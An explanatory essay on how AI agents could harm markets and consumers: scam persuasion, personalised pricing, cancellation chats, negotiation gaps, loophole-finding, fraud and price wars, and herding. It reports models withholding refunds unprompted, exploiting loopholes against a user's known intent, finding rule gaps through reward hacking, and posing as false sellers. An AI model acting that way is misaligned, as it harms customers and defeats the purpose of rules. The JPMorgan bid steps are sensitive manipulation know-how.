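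The researchers also had 22 volunteers chat with two strangers for a week, without telling them that one was an AI agent. On the last day, each stranger asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The AI persuaded ten volunteers (46%) and the human four (18%). The humans were university staff with six hours of training, and the two strangers recommended different apps. The test is therefore good evidence that an AI agent can keep up a friendship for a week, but weak evidence that it would outperform a professional scammer.

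*Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which people earned money for correct quiz answers while a human or Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to talk them into a particular answer. Claude succeeded about 68% of the time, compared with 60% for humans who could earn a bonus for succeeding. People earned less when Claude persuaded them to choose wrong answers and more when it persuaded them to choose right ones.

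Cost is still an obstacle to full automation. Insiders told Gressel and colleagues that trafficked labour was cheaper than AI, and none reported a fully automated scam. The figure of $0.40 per conversation is therefore too low for a friendship lasting several weeks, at least at 2025 prices. Senior staff also handle the final stage, when the victim sends money. But if their work costs $500 per victim and only one reply in 500 gets that far, it adds an average of $1 per reply.

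If AI becomes cheaper than forced labour, syndicates may traffic fewer workers and defraud more people. AI models might not refuse to help, because the early stages of the scam consist of friendly conversation. As with Byrd's trading agent, there is little to refuse when a system does only the innocent-looking part of a fraud. Three commercial content filters correctly flagged none of 250 simulated romance-baiting chats.

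### Prices fitted to each buyer

Lawful sellers also profit from knowing their customers. In January 2025, staff at the US Federal Trade Commission reported that pricing firms could use a shopper's location, browsing history and mouse movements to set individual prices. The staff described what the tools could do but did not measure how much more anyone paid.

Personal prices aren't always harmful. Suppose a product costs $20 to make, and a rich buyer would pay $100 for it and a poorer buyer $40. A seller who has to choose a single price charges $100 and sells only to the rich buyer. If she can charge each buyer a different price, she also sells to the poorer one for slightly under $40, which creates another $20 of value.

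With four poorer buyers instead of one, the best single price is $40, because five sales at a $20 profit each earn more than one at $80. Everybody already buys at that price, so charging the rich buyer $100 adds no sales and only moves $60 from him to the seller. Whether personal prices help poorer buyers therefore depends partly on whether a single price would have shut them out.

The best-known field test of personal pricing took place at ZipRecruiter, a website where employers advertise jobs. The economists Jean-Pierre Dubé and Sanjog Misra (2023) offered new customers randomly chosen prices, used the results to predict what each customer would pay, and tested the personal prices on further customers. They estimated that personal prices would raise profit by 19% compared with the best single price. More than 60% of customers would pay less, but customers as a group would be worse off because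 the others would pay so much more.

The most profitable single price was well above what ZipRecruiter had been charging, so a customer whose personal price was lower than that single price might still pay more than before. The customers were also employers, so the study can't show whether poorer households would gain from personal pricing.

Households might well be worse off, because willingness to pay reflects need as well as wealth. Someone without a car may pay more for groceries because she can't reach another shop. A pricing program that learns from past sales would charge her more without any concept of poverty.

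### Obstacles to leaving, and offers in hard times

Companies can also profit by making it tiresome to leave. Suppose a company makes customers go through a chat before they can cancel a $10-a-month subscription they no longer use, and one in ten gives in and stays for another three months. Each chat brings in $3 on average, so the company would lose money using a human operator who costs $6 per chat but make money using an AI agent that costs $0.20.

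For every ten customers, the company gains $28. One customer loses $30, and each of the ten loses ten minutes, worth $5. Together they lose $80, nearly three times what the company gains. The niche is therefore clearly perverse, whereas the rich buyer's $60 was just a transfer.

Before they had AI agents, companies already made money from customers who failed to cancel subscriptions. Liran Einav, Ben Klopack and Neale Mahoney studied ten subscription services and found that customers were much more likely to cancel when their payment card was replaced and they had to decide whether to keep paying. The economists estimated that customers' inattention raised the services' revenue by between 14% and more than 200%. In 2025 Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle Federal Trade Commission claims that it had enrolled people in Prime without proper consent and made it hard to leave. Amazon staff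 had called the cancellation process "Iliad", after Homer's long epic.

Agents can also profit by withholding refunds, as several models in the vending-machine simulations did without being told to. *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), from Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), lists refunds among the jobs that businesses might give to agents. The law firm TLT, summarising the CMA's concerns, notes that an agent that rejects valid refunds or misstates cancellation rights can quickly harm many consumers. An agent that misunderstands the refund policy could make the same mistake with every customer, whereas a clerk would make it only with the customers she serves.

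The CMA holds a business responsible if its agent breaks the law, even if nobody intended it to. According to Ashurst's *Free agent?*, the regulator can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. The fine *F* can therefore be large, and *q* needn't be small, because wrongful refusals leave written records. The fine is a weaker deterrent against chats that are merely tedious, because it is harder to say when tedium becomes illegal.

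An agent that can see somebody's bank balance or read her messages could also time its offers to moments of hardship. A loan offered on the day her boiler breaks may be what she needs, but it becomes exploitative if the lender charges more because she has no time to look elsewhere. There seem to be no good measurements of how often sellers do this, but a regulator can limit the damage without proving why an offer arrived when it did. British rules have capped the cost of payday loans at 0.8% a day since 2015, so a lender can charge at most £33.60 for lending £300 for two weeks.

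### When a strong agent bargains with a weak one

If buyers and sellers both use agents, the side with the worse agent may lose money. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models haggle over real products, from electronics to houses. The buyer knew the retail price and its own budget, but only the seller knew the wholesale cost. They compared 39 deals that every pairing had completed, treating DeepSeek-R1 as the strong model.

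| Buyer | Seller | Average discount from retail | Average payment compared with strong against strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Strong | 6.1% | – |
| GPT-3.5 | Strong | 3.0% | 2.1% more |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Strong | 5.1% | 1.1% more |
| Strong | Qwen2.5-14B | 11.3% | 6.9% less |
| Strong | GPT-3.5 | 17.4% | 14.1% less |

A weak buyer lost only 2.1%, or $420 on a $20,000 car. Weak sellers lost much more. Zhu and colleagues describe the worst of them as earning 14% less, but that figure is the drop in price, and profit would drop far more. If an item costs the seller $80 and normally sells for $100, a 14% price cut reduces the profit by about 70%.

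Buyers with large budgets also often revealed them when asked, and some then paid more than the retail price. Average discounts were nearly nine percentage points larger for buyers with the smallest budgets than for those with the largest. This favours poorer buyers, but some weak models ignored their spending limits, particularly when the limits were low. The smallest Qwen model in the main tests went over budget about 12% of the time. An owner can prevent her agent from revealing her bank balance by not telling the agent what it is, but her bank has to enforce a spending limit that the agent may ignore.

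These models are now old, and newer work gives a more mixed picture. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) tested models including GPT-5.2 in supply-chain negotiations. It found that greater ability tended to make deals more balanced, and that a more capable buyer doesn't necessarily get a better deal for itself. Agreement was efficient but slow, even with three times as much profit to share.

*Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026) gives another reason to doubt that language models can easily exploit people in conversation. The researchers told agents what the other side wanted. The agents understood this early and accurately, but knowing it didn't reliably get them better deals. Opening offers had more influence on the outcome. A seller could avoid this weakness by having an ordinary pricing program set the price and using the language model only to defend it.

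The gap between stronger and weaker agents may also depend on what they are bargaining over. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) examined 15,000 negotiations between five leading models and found that the weaker ones did better only on high-value items. These items had a wider gap between the least the seller would accept and the most the buyer would pay, so a clumsy strategy could still succeed. If the pattern holds in shops, a weaker agent would do worst on small purchases with thin margins.

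### Whether a buyer's own agent would help

Someone who never haggles would otherwise pay full price, so she could save money even if her agent loses to a better one. Even GPT-3.5 got 3% off. This assumes that her agent stays within budget and that sellers don't raise their retail prices once every customer starts haggling.

An agent would probably help more with chores that people put off. It could notice the unused subscription, sit through the cancellation chat and refuse to give in. The company would then pay $0.20 for a chat that never worked, and would have no reason to keep offering it. The CMA notes in *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026) that chores such as comparing tariffs and resolving complaints weigh most on households with little time or confidence. These effects are forecasts, however, and the CMA found that businesses still mostly give agents narrow tasks and often involve a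 human.

The regulator's main worry is that the agent might not be a "faithful servant". Suppose a free shopping agent finds two energy tariffs. One would save its user $200 a year and pay the agent nothing, while the other would save her $120 and pay the agent a $50 commission. If it recommends the second, she misses out on $80 but is probably still pleased. Unlike a customer who is refused a refund, she has no visible reason to complain. She may also find it hard to switch to a better agent if she can't take her data and preferences with her.

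On 30 October 2026 the CMA and three other British regulators published a joint statement on how existing law applies to personal agents. Requiring agents to disclose commissions would help, but the user would still have to read the disclosure and compare tariffs, which is the work she wanted to avoid. Charging her a monthly fee instead of taking commissions would remove much of the conflict of interest, but the households that could gain most from an agent may be least able to pay for one.

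## Using rules against their purpose

Many profitable schemes satisfy the wording of a rule but defeat its purpose. Some refrigerant factories, for example, made waste gas to collect credits for burning it. Similarly, a company that has to disclose its shopping agent's commissions can do so on page 40 of its terms of service, which leaves its customers no better informed.

Such schemes face weaker barriers than most. The expected punishment is often small, because it is hard to punish someone who has broken no rule, and many people feel less guilty about using a loophole than about lying. The main remaining barrier is the skill and patience needed to find the loophole.

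### Schneier's argument

In *The Coming AI Hackers*, the computer-security writer Bruce Schneier (2021) observed that any large set of rules has gaps, particularly where the rules interact. US tax statutes run to about 2,600 pages, and regulations and rulings bring the total to about 70,000. Thousands of lawyers and accountants already search them for loopholes, but Schneier argued that an AI system could consider far more possibilities, including kinds that people wouldn't think of.

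Schneier also argued that AI lacks people's unspoken sense of what a rule is for. Volkswagen's engineers programmed cars to control their emissions fully only during official tests, and they knew they were cheating. An AI system told to maximise performance and pass the tests might produce the same design without any concept of cheating. His last premise was that governments amend rules too slowly to keep up.

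He expected ambiguity to protect most rules for some time, because a program needed them in a form it could compute with. Language models have weakened that protection, since they can read rules as written.

They have also cast doubt on his premise about purpose. In *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes*, Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2025) told models to keep as many of their possessions as they could while complying with a user's requests. The user then asked for "some" of them, such as gold rings. Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, handed over exactly one item in 318 of 480 trials. When the researchers asked it separately what the user wanted, it always answered that the user wanted more than one. Claude 3.7 Sonnet handed over more, but it exploited ambiguously worded tax laws and game rules.

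The researchers created the conflict between the goal and the request, so these results don't show how often models look for loopholes in ordinary work. But they do affect which remedy would work. Explaining each rule's purpose would help if models exploited gaps out of ignorance, but a model that already understands the purpose needs some reason to respect it.

### JPMorgan's electricity bids

One of the best-documented human cases took place in California's electricity market. The state's grid operator holds one auction for the next day's electricity and another shortly before delivery. In 2010 JPMorgan controlled two gas-fired units at Huntington Beach that produced electricity at about $45 per megawatt-hour (MWh), while market prices averaged $30 to $35. The units rarely ran, and they lost money from January to August.

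The operator guarantees that a plant it schedules for the next day will earn at least what it bid. If the market pays less, a top-up covers the difference. The rules also let owners bid up to twice their estimated costs for the lowest output at which a plant can run reliably. FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2013), issued by the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, describes what JPMorgan did from September 2010:

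1. It asked about $90 per MWh for the minimum output.
2. It bid −$30 per MWh for any output above the minimum, which meant offering to pay the operator to take the electricity.
3. After winning a place in the next day's schedule, it bid slightly above the market price in the second auction. The operator's software then usually cut the plant back to its minimum, and JPMorgan bought back the extra electricity it had sold.

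Each bid looked like a way to lose money, but together they made the plant look cheap. Suppose the plant bid $90 per MWh for its minimum output of 91 MWh and −$30 per MWh for another 130 MWh. The average price would be (91 × $90 − 130 × $30) ÷ 221, or about $19 per MWh, which is below a market price of $33. The negative bid cost JPMorgan little, because the operator normally pays sellers the market price and the plant often didn't produce the extra electricity.

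The profit came from a flaw in the top-up formula. When the plant fell back to its minimum, the top-up paid the full $90 instead of only the $57 difference between $90 and the $33 market price. JPMorgan also kept the $33, so it received $123 for electricity that cost $45 to make.

FERC gives the following figures, which leave out the rent on the plants:

| | One unit, 22 September 2010 | Both units, September 2010 to March 2011 |
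|---|---|---|
| Market revenue | $71,962 | $21.9 million |
| Fuel and operating costs | $106,567 | $29.5 million |
| Result at market prices | −$34,605 | −$7.6 million |
| Top-up payments | $159,987 | $34.6 million |
| Profit | $125,382 | $27.0 million |

The top-up was a transfer from California's electricity buyers, so it cancels out of the total. If the market price measures what the electricity was worth, the day's total was a net loss of $34,605, because the plant used $106,567 of fuel and other resources to make electricity worth $71,962. The niche was therefore perverse, and the top-up hid the whole loss.

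FERC's investigators examined twelve strategies. In another, JPMorgan bid −$30 for the hours before midnight, then asked $999 for the two hours after it. The operator's software planned one day at a time and a plant can't stop instantly, so the operator paid $999 for electricity when the market price was about $12. An attempt in the Midwest lost $139,000 in a day because the software there blocked the top-ups.

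This kind of scheme seems well suited to a persistent search program. The rules were formulas, success could be measured in dollars, and JPMorgan received a daily report on which bids the operator had accepted. The investigators concluded that JPMorgan had learnt to predict the operator's software by testing it and watching how it responded, which is close to reinforcement learning. Each attempt took only a day or two, so a program would soon get feedback on whether a combination of apparently foolish bids had made money. Like the trading models discussed earlier, it would still need a good simulation to practise in.

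### How well AI finds the gaps

In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) tried something similar with simulated versions of 32 other sets of real rules. The authorities had later amended these rules to close loopholes, and the researchers removed the amendments. A language model read the old rules and a description of what would score points, then wrote a plan. A second model simulated the outcome and scored it. The researchers trained the first model by reinforcement learning, with rewards based on these scores, and after each round they added rules to close the loopholes it had used.

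The model's plans used 61% of the loopholes that the real amendments had closed, although nobody had told it to look for loopholes. In a simulation of airline tickets, where it earned points for cheap travel, one plan matched nine of ten real amendments. The plan included buying a cheaper ticket to a more distant city and getting off at the connection.

It is less clear how much the training contributed. The same model without this training found 54% when the researchers asked it for the same number of plans. In 20 invented worlds with planted loopholes, the untrained model did better, by 61% to 52%. Many of the real loopholes were public knowledge, so the model may have memorised some of them. The experiment is good evidence that a fairly small model can find loopholes when asked only for a high score, but weaker evidence that reinforcement learning causes this.

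*LegalSim* (Badhe, 2025) trained agents in simulated lawsuits, where they learnt procedurally valid ways to run up the other side's costs. This is unsurprising, since the training rewarded them partly for raising those costs.

Tax law is harder to exploit. *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?* (Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2025) compiled 36 known American tax strategies, each of which took an expert at least nine hours to reconstruct. Given the relevant law, the client's situation and the goal, OpenAI's o1-preview wrote a fully working strategy in 11 cases and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in seven. In one o1-preview strategy that appears to be new, a fund takes a loss while the client owns most of it, then takes the matching gain after other people do.

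Those models date from 2024, and newer ones would probably do better. But the study also found that checking was unreliable. When the researchers altered each strategy so that it would definitely fail, Claude Sonnet 4 still judged 20 of the 36 altered versions viable. If a program wrote 100 strategies and 30 worked, a checker that approved all 30 and the same share of the failures would approve about 39 bad ones, more than half of its approvals. Slow feedback probably protects tax law better than ambiguity does. JPMorgan learnt the next day whether a bid had worked, but a taxpayer may wait years for an audit, or never have one.

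Translating the law into code gives a more reliable check but takes much more labour. In *Can AI expose tax loopholes?* (2025), Fratrič, Holzenberger and Restrepo Amariles coded some corporate and tax rules and had a program search through ways a multinational company could arrange its subsidiaries. They compared only arrangements with the same underlying business, which ought to pay roughly the same tax. Some paid far less, and the most profitable group of arrangements relied on the Dutch half of the "Double Irish with a Dutch Sandwich", a notorious scheme for moving profits to tax havens.

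### Searching on the government's side

The same methods could help governments. Schneier suggested searching tax bills for loopholes before legislators vote on them, and Liu and colleagues proposed stress-testing rules before they take effect. Blair-Stanek and colleagues gave their full collection of strategies to researchers at the US Internal Revenue Service but released only five to the public.

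A government's search for gaps in a new law helps most when it finds the same ones a tax adviser would. Suppose the law has 100 gaps, and the government and the adviser each find 61. If they find the same 61, the government can close every gap the adviser would have used. If their searches are independent, the adviser still finds about 24 that the government missed. Using the same tools should increase the overlap, but an adviser with a better model or more patience will still find gaps the government missed.

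Current tools also make mistakes that matter to a legislator. In *LLM-Assisted Formalization Enables Deterministic Detection of Statutory Inconsistency* (2025), GPT-4o found a known inconsistency in the US tax code with only one of three prompting methods. The researchers concluded that reliable detection needs a separate program that applies formal logic.

Tax authorities seem to use AI mainly to catch people who break existing rules, which doesn't help against someone who complies with a badly written one. Bloomberg Tax's *AI Slashes VAT Non-Compliance Tracking Time, OECD Official Says* (2026) reports that some authorities have cut the time spent tracking unpaid value-added tax from nine months to three.

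New rules can also fail to close a loophole. When Liu and colleagues extended the training to 100 rounds in five of their simulations, the model kept finding loopholes. A model had written the new rules, and many of them banned the wording of the previous plan but still allowed the mechanism behind it.

Some gaps in the rules stay open because somebody wanted them. Schneier notes that lobbyists try to insert provisions that benefit their clients, and cites a special break for oil and gas partnerships in the 2017 US tax law. A search for such gaps might embarrass the legislators responsible, but those who wanted a gap have no reason to close it.

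### Judging conduct by its purpose

A regulator can also punish conduct that fits a rule's wording but defeats its purpose. According to *FERC Approves Enforcement Settlement Regarding California Bidding Practices*, a law firm note on JD Supra, JPMorgan's bids appeared consistent with the California operator's rules. FERC relied instead on a general ban on manipulation, which it had deliberately left broad because "no list of prohibited activities could be all-inclusive". Its staff argued that the bids were deceptive because they appeared economic in the software but were meant only to trigger top-ups.

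JPMorgan settled in July 2013 without admitting or denying the violations. It gave up $125 million in alleged profits and paid a $285 million penalty. Husch Blackwell's *Another Shoe Drops as FERC Settles JP Morgan Investigation* adds that JPMorgan also dropped claims for further payments, reportedly worth over $250 million. Leaving those claims aside, a firm that expected to gain $125 million if it wasn't caught and lose $285 million if it was would be deterred only if its chance of getting caught was above about 30%.

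A broad ban can cover schemes that nobody predicted, but it makes the law less certain for honest traders, who can't always tell which clever bids a regulator will later call manipulation. Whether it is illegal to defeat a system's purpose also depends on which law applies. The brothers who took $25 million from Ethereum trading bots were acquitted partly because violating the spirit of a system is not in itself fraud.

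The ban requires intent, which may be harder to prove when an agent designs the scheme. JPMorgan's staff had described their "new asset optimization strategy" in slides they sent to executives, but an agent that tried a million combinations and kept the most profitable might leave only a list of bids and results.

### Which side is faster

None of these studies measures whether AI finds gaps faster than governments close them. Schneier says governments are too slow, but gives only examples.

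The examples span very different lengths of time. In December 2017 some Americans planned to prepay their property taxes before a new limit on deductions took effect, and the Internal Revenue Service ruled on the idea that same month. Fratrič and colleagues date the use of the Double Irish with a Dutch Sandwich from roughly 2000 to 2020.

JPMorgan's case falls between the two. According to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Grants CAISO's Request for Declaratory Order* (2013), the flawed formula was in force from April 2009 to March 2011. The operator therefore closed the gap about six months after JPMorgan started using it, and within three weeks JPMorgan was using another strategy. California and the Midwest eventually needed five urgent rule changes to block its bidding. A program that searched continuously for such gaps could presumably have switched strategies sooner.

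Governments may also write rules faster. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) cites press reports that the United Arab Emirates plans to write laws with AI and that the Trump administration plans to write regulations with it. But once drafted, a tax amendment still needs a majority to pass, and a hastily drafted one may contain new gaps.

Regulators can reduce the reward for finding a gap first by applying corrections retroactively. FERC made several of the emergency changes effective from the day the operator asked for them, so JPMorgan gained nothing from the weeks of deliberation. In June 2013 it also let the California operator recover about $52 million that the flawed formula had overpaid since April 2009. Retroactive corrections can be unfair, though, because some of the sellers who had to repay money may have only bid normally under the rules of the time.

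## How the damage reaches markets and bystanders

California's grid operator could recover the overpaid top-ups because it knew who had received them. Most damage to a market is harder to trace. If fraud puts people off buying used cars online, nobody can say which honest seller lost which sale. An agent can also harm people it never deals with by starting a price war, driving away the firms that make trading easy, or reacting in the same way as thousands of other agents.

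### Distrust that drives out honest sellers

In 1970 George Akerlof explained how bad goods can drive good ones out of a market, using the example of used cars. Suppose a good car is worth $10,000 to a buyer and $8,000 to its owner, while a bad one (a "lemon") is worth $4,000 to a buyer and $2,000 to its owner. Buyers can't tell them apart, so they pay the average value. With 100 good cars and 40 lemons on sale, the average is about $8,290, and every owner is willing to sell.

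Suppose one principal has an agent list another 20 lemons under 20 false names. Once buyers realise how many lemons there are, the price they will pay falls to $7,750. At that price, the owners of good cars would rather keep them, so only lemons remain and the price drops to $4,000. The principal makes $40,000, while everyone else loses $200,000 in total, the value of the 100 good sales that no longer happen. This makes the niche both perverse and destabilising. Real owners would differ in how much they value their cars, so they would probably leave the market a few at a time.

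Running 20 false sellers used to take a lot of work. *Agent Bazaar* (Karten, Crow and Jin, 2026) gave this job to a language model. In the paper's simulation, twelve language-model sellers offered used cars to twelve language-model buyers over 50 rounds. One principal controlled zero, three, six or nine of the sellers, depending on the run. Its sellers offered only poor cars and described them as better ones, each in a different style. Buyers rated their purchases, and when a false seller's approval fell below 30%, the principal replaced that seller's name with a new one that started at 80%.

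The buyers resisted fraud fairly well. With three false sellers, less than 5% of the money went to fraud. With nine, the share was 10% to 17%, even though three-quarters of the sellers were false. Trade fell from about ten bids a round to six, which looks like the effect Akerlof described. But each false seller took the place of an honest one, so buyers may have bought less because there were fewer good cars. Karten and colleagues fixed the number of honest sellers in advance, so the simulation can't show whether fraud would have driven honest sellers out.

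The buyers also didn't use seller ratings consistently, even though honest sellers had nearly perfect ratings and false ones drifted down to 40% or 50%. In a market where half the sellers were false, the researchers told buyers to check the price, the description and the rating against one another. The share of money going to fraud fell by about 30%, and buyers went from large losses to roughly breaking even.

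A website could also make false names less useful by starting every new seller with a low rating, but honest newcomers would then have to sell cheaply until they had earned a better one.

### Sellers who undercut one another into bankruptcy

*Agent Bazaar* includes a second market, in which five firms sell the same product for 365 simulated days. Each firm starts with $500, pays $1 for each unit and has overheads of $2 a day. About 30 customers arrive each day, and each one compares a few firms' prices and buys from the cheapest. The table shows the results when each customer compared three firms. Each row covers three runs, or 15 firms.

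| Model running the firms | Firms that went bankrupt | Average final price |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 87% | $3.42 |
| GPT-5.4 | 67% | $3.69 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | $1.94 |

The Gemini and GPT firms undercut one another until they were selling for less than $1 and losing money on every unit. Once most had failed, the survivors charged more than three times what the product cost them.

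This is nearly the opposite of the collusion in the earlier pricing experiments, where copies of one language model kept prices high. One likely reason is that a seller that charges slightly more than its rival here loses every customer who sees both prices, whereas in those experiments it lost only some of its customers.

Selling below cost loses money at first, but a firm can profit from it by outlasting its competitors. If all 30 customers keep buying, a lone survivor charging $3.42 earns about $71 a day before tax, while one of five firms sharing the same customers at $1.94 earns less than $4. An agent could therefore start a price war on purpose, though nothing Karten and colleagues report suggests that a model planned one.

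The researchers then told some firms to keep their prices above cost whatever their rivals did. When customers saw only one firm's price, having three of the five firms do this kept bankruptcies between 13% and 20%. When customers compared three prices, all five firms had to follow the instruction to limit bankruptcies in the Gemini market. When customers saw every price, more than 65% of firms failed even if all five followed it.

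Karten and colleagues conclude that showing customers more prices makes markets less stable. The rules they set may account for much of this result. If customers see every price, a firm that charges one cent more than the cheapest sells nothing. It still has to pay its overheads and, according to the formula for profit, a 5% tax on its cash every day. At that rate, it would go bankrupt in about 51 days, even if nobody ever sold below cost. Few real shops pay such a tax or lose all their customers because of a one-cent difference in price.

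### How far training helped

The researchers also trained a small open model, Qwen 3.5 9B, by reinforcement learning in both markets. Training it to run firms took about a day. Its firms' survival rate rose from 21% to 87%, and that of untrained competitors in the same market rose from zero to 68%. The trained firms kept their prices near $2, so their rivals had no reason to sell below cost.

At the hardest stage that training reached, at least three of the five firms were still trained ones, so this doesn't show that one well-behaved agent can steady a market full of aggressive ones. The model improved much less as a buyer, identifying 92% of false sellers after training, compared with 88% before.

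Karten and colleagues combined stability, honesty, survival and profit into one score. Their trained model got 0.79, the highest of the 20 models tested. Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 0.60, GPT-5.4 got 0.38, and the same Qwen model without that training got 0.47. Only the trained model had practised in these markets, which makes its lead over much larger models less surprising.

The score also leaves out how much customers pay. Five firms selling a combined 30 units a day need about $1.33 per unit to cover the product and their overheads, before tax. At $2, customers pay about 50% more than that. A cartel would score well, since its members would survive, make money and keep their prices steady.

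The training was cheap, which is encouraging, but much of the benefit went to competitors. A firm that pays for training would normally want a model that makes more money for itself.

### When reactions feed on one another

In financial markets, agents can cause trouble without lying or selling below cost. Suppose a share is trading for $1 less than it is worth, and every agent that notices buys enough to close 2% of the gap. Fifty agents close it exactly. If more than fifty buy at once, they push the price above what the share is worth, notice the new gap, and sell.

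| Agents reacting at once | Size of each gap compared with the last | Gap after ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | $0 |
| 90 | 0.8 | $0.11 |
| 110 | 1.2 | $6.19 |

With 90 agents, the gap shrinks from $1 to 80 cents, then to 64 cents, and dies away. With 110, it grows to $1.20, then to $1.44. In general, *n* agents multiply the gap by 1 − 0.02*n* each time, so the market becomes unstable when there are more than 100. Each agent would have been right to buy if the others hadn't bought too.

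The timing matters as much as the number. Suppose the same 110 agents, with the same money, are split into two groups of 55, and the second group acts only after seeing what the first has done. The first group pushes the price 10 cents too high, and the second leaves it one cent too low. This is the best argument that varied agents steady a market, but it depends on the agents behaving differently. Agents from two companies may react alike if they learnt from much the same data.

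In 1953 Milton Friedman argued that speculators who destabilise prices lose money, because they have to buy when prices are high and sell when they are low. The example fits his argument, since the 90 agents pay an average of 10 cents less than each share is worth, while the 110 pay 10 cents more. Agents that learn from their losses should therefore trade less until the market steadies, but the argument fails if an agent can pass its losses on to somebody else.

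### Why profit-seekers join a herd

*Learning AI Agents, Market Makers, and Stress in Automated Markets* (Aldridge, 2026) models a market in which news moves the price each period and a herd of traders pushes it further in the direction of its last move. If the herd moves the price as much as a typical piece of news does, a fall is followed by another fall 84% of the time, and a run of falls lasts 6.3 periods on average (1 ÷ 0.16). If the same number of traders bet against the last move, a fall is followed by another 16% of the time, and a run lasts 1.2 periods on average.

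A regulator can tell the two markets apart by counting how often one price move follows another in the same direction. Volatility and trading volume don't help, because they are the same in both. By Aldridge's formula, 42 observations are enough to tell the markets apart correctly 99% of the time. If the herd's effect is only a tenth as large, the regulator may need about 4,100 observations, or nearly six months of hourly prices.

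Aldridge then adds traders who want only profit. They can join the herd, bet against it or stay out. Betting against it always loses money in the model. Joining pays if enough others join too, because their trades make each trend more likely to continue. In simulations with learning agents, either almost all of them therefore ended up joining or almost none did. When 15% joined at the start, the share joining fell to about 1%. When 40% did, it rose to 98%, and the average run of price falls lasted 3.6 periods instead of 2.6. The herd bears the losses, as the trend-followers did when speculators deliberately inflated a price.

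### When market makers leave

Market makers can counteract the herd because other traders pay them to take the opposite side. In Aldridge's example, when there are no profit-seekers in the market, market makers shorten the average run of price falls from 2.6 periods to 2.0. They earn 0.20 on each unit they take from the herd and lose 0.30 times the chance that the price keeps moving in the same direction, so they make money only while that chance is below two-thirds.

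Profit-seekers who join the herd raise this chance. When it passes two-thirds and one market maker leaves, trends last longer, so the other market makers lose more and leave as well. In the example, all the market makers leave once the profit-seekers have 1.7 times as much capital in the market as the herd, and they don't come back until that ratio falls below 0.7. Between those two levels, whether the market has market makers depends on what happened earlier.

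In this example, their departure modestly lengthens the average run of falls, from 3.0 periods to 3.4. The model measures only how long falls last, but an investor who needs cash during one also has a harder time finding a buyer.

A fee on all trades could make joining the herd unprofitable, but Aldridge shows that no such fee would lead anyone to bet against the herd. She recommends paying market makers more so that they stay in the market through stronger trends.

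These results depend on a herd that never learns and on traders who don't know the asset's price elsewhere. A trader who sees that a currency is cheaper here than on another exchange has a good reason to buy while the herd is selling. Aldridge's data also show no herding on average. For three cryptocurrencies between March 2024 and February 2026, the direction of one hourly price movement was almost no help in predicting the direction of the next. Very bad hours did tend to cluster, but she attributes this to turbulent periods in general.

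An earlier study of the same data shows even less about harm to the market. In *Agentic AI in Automated Markets*, Aldridge, Belleau-Bhowmik and colleagues (2026) trained one agent to follow trends, one to limit its risks, and a "manipulator" to trade as often as possible. The trend-follower had frequent but short spells of heavy losses, and the manipulator had fewer but longer ones. Each agent traded alone against recorded prices that didn't respond to its orders, so the manipulator couldn't move the market. The researchers did only one training run for each setting, and they describe the results as a reason for further tests.

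### Sharing the same mistakes

Agents may also trade alike because they get the same information. In a model by Meng and Chen (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk*, investors' AI systems share some of their errors. Their predictions move prices, and the systems then learn from those prices. Each round of this adds a fraction *r* of the round before, so a loss of $1 grows to

1 + *r* + *r*² + … = 1 / (1 − *r*).

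Meng and Chen estimate that *r* is between 0.15 and 0.35. Because *r* is below 1, the reactions die away, but they would still make losses in a crisis 18% to 54% larger.

Meng and Chen analysed the quarterly holdings of 10,957 US investment managers from 2013 to 2024. Among the managers they classify as AI users, returns differed from one manager to another about as much in a crisis as in calm periods. Among the rest, the differences were 41% larger in a crisis. Meng and Chen take this as a sign that the AI users make their mistakes together at all times. They acknowledge that this is a weak test because the data are quarterly and cover few crises. They also estimated how many managers use AI partly from how similar the managers' holdings had become, which makes it hard to use that similarity as evidence of AI's effects.

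A more basic problem is that the model's equations contradict Meng and Chen's explanation. They say that AI reduces the market's depth, so that an order of a given size moves the price more. But in their equations, AI reduces an order's effect on the price, which by their own definition makes the market *deeper*. Their formula for *r* divides by a version of this effect, so *r* rises as the effect falls. It is hard to see why a crisis should get worse when each sale moves the price less. Until somebody explains why, the 18% to 54% range deserves little weight.

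Meng and Chen argue that AI can make markets riskier, but they accept that it can make prices more accurate and trading cheaper if few investors use it or if investors' systems differ enough.

### What central banks have said

The Bank of England warned in April 2025 that trading models might learn to cause market stress. Six months later, Jonathan Hall, an outside member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, told a parliamentary committee that AI in financial markets then posed no systemic risk (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). He mentioned herding as a possible future problem.

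The same parliamentary committee accused the Bank of waiting to see what would happen. The Bank disagreed, and Reuters' *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026) reports that the Bank was planning to test for herding that could make a sell-off worse. In June, deputy governor Breeden (2026) said in *Agents of change* that trading firms still used autonomous AI mainly for lower-risk work such as research, but that this could change quickly. The Bank was working with the Bundesbank and the Bank for International Settlements on simulations to find out which features of an agent's design lead to herding. She also suggested that an agent's goals might include public policy objectives as well as profit.

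By November 2026 Hall was warning that trading agents could collude, make prices swing more and threaten the supply of liquidity (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). This is consistent with his 2025 statement, which was about the present rather than what might happen. Two weeks later, the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) said that recent incidents had shown how hard it is to control "both individual agents and multi-agent dynamics".

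Firms still give their agents little autonomy. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) describes an official survey in which 80% of the firms that answered in full used agents to support decisions that people still controlled. Only 22% had agents with conditional autonomy, and 2% had agents with broad autonomy. The committee considered agent use limited in the most important parts of the financial system. That would keep the immediate risk low, though a few large firms could matter far more than their share of the survey responses.

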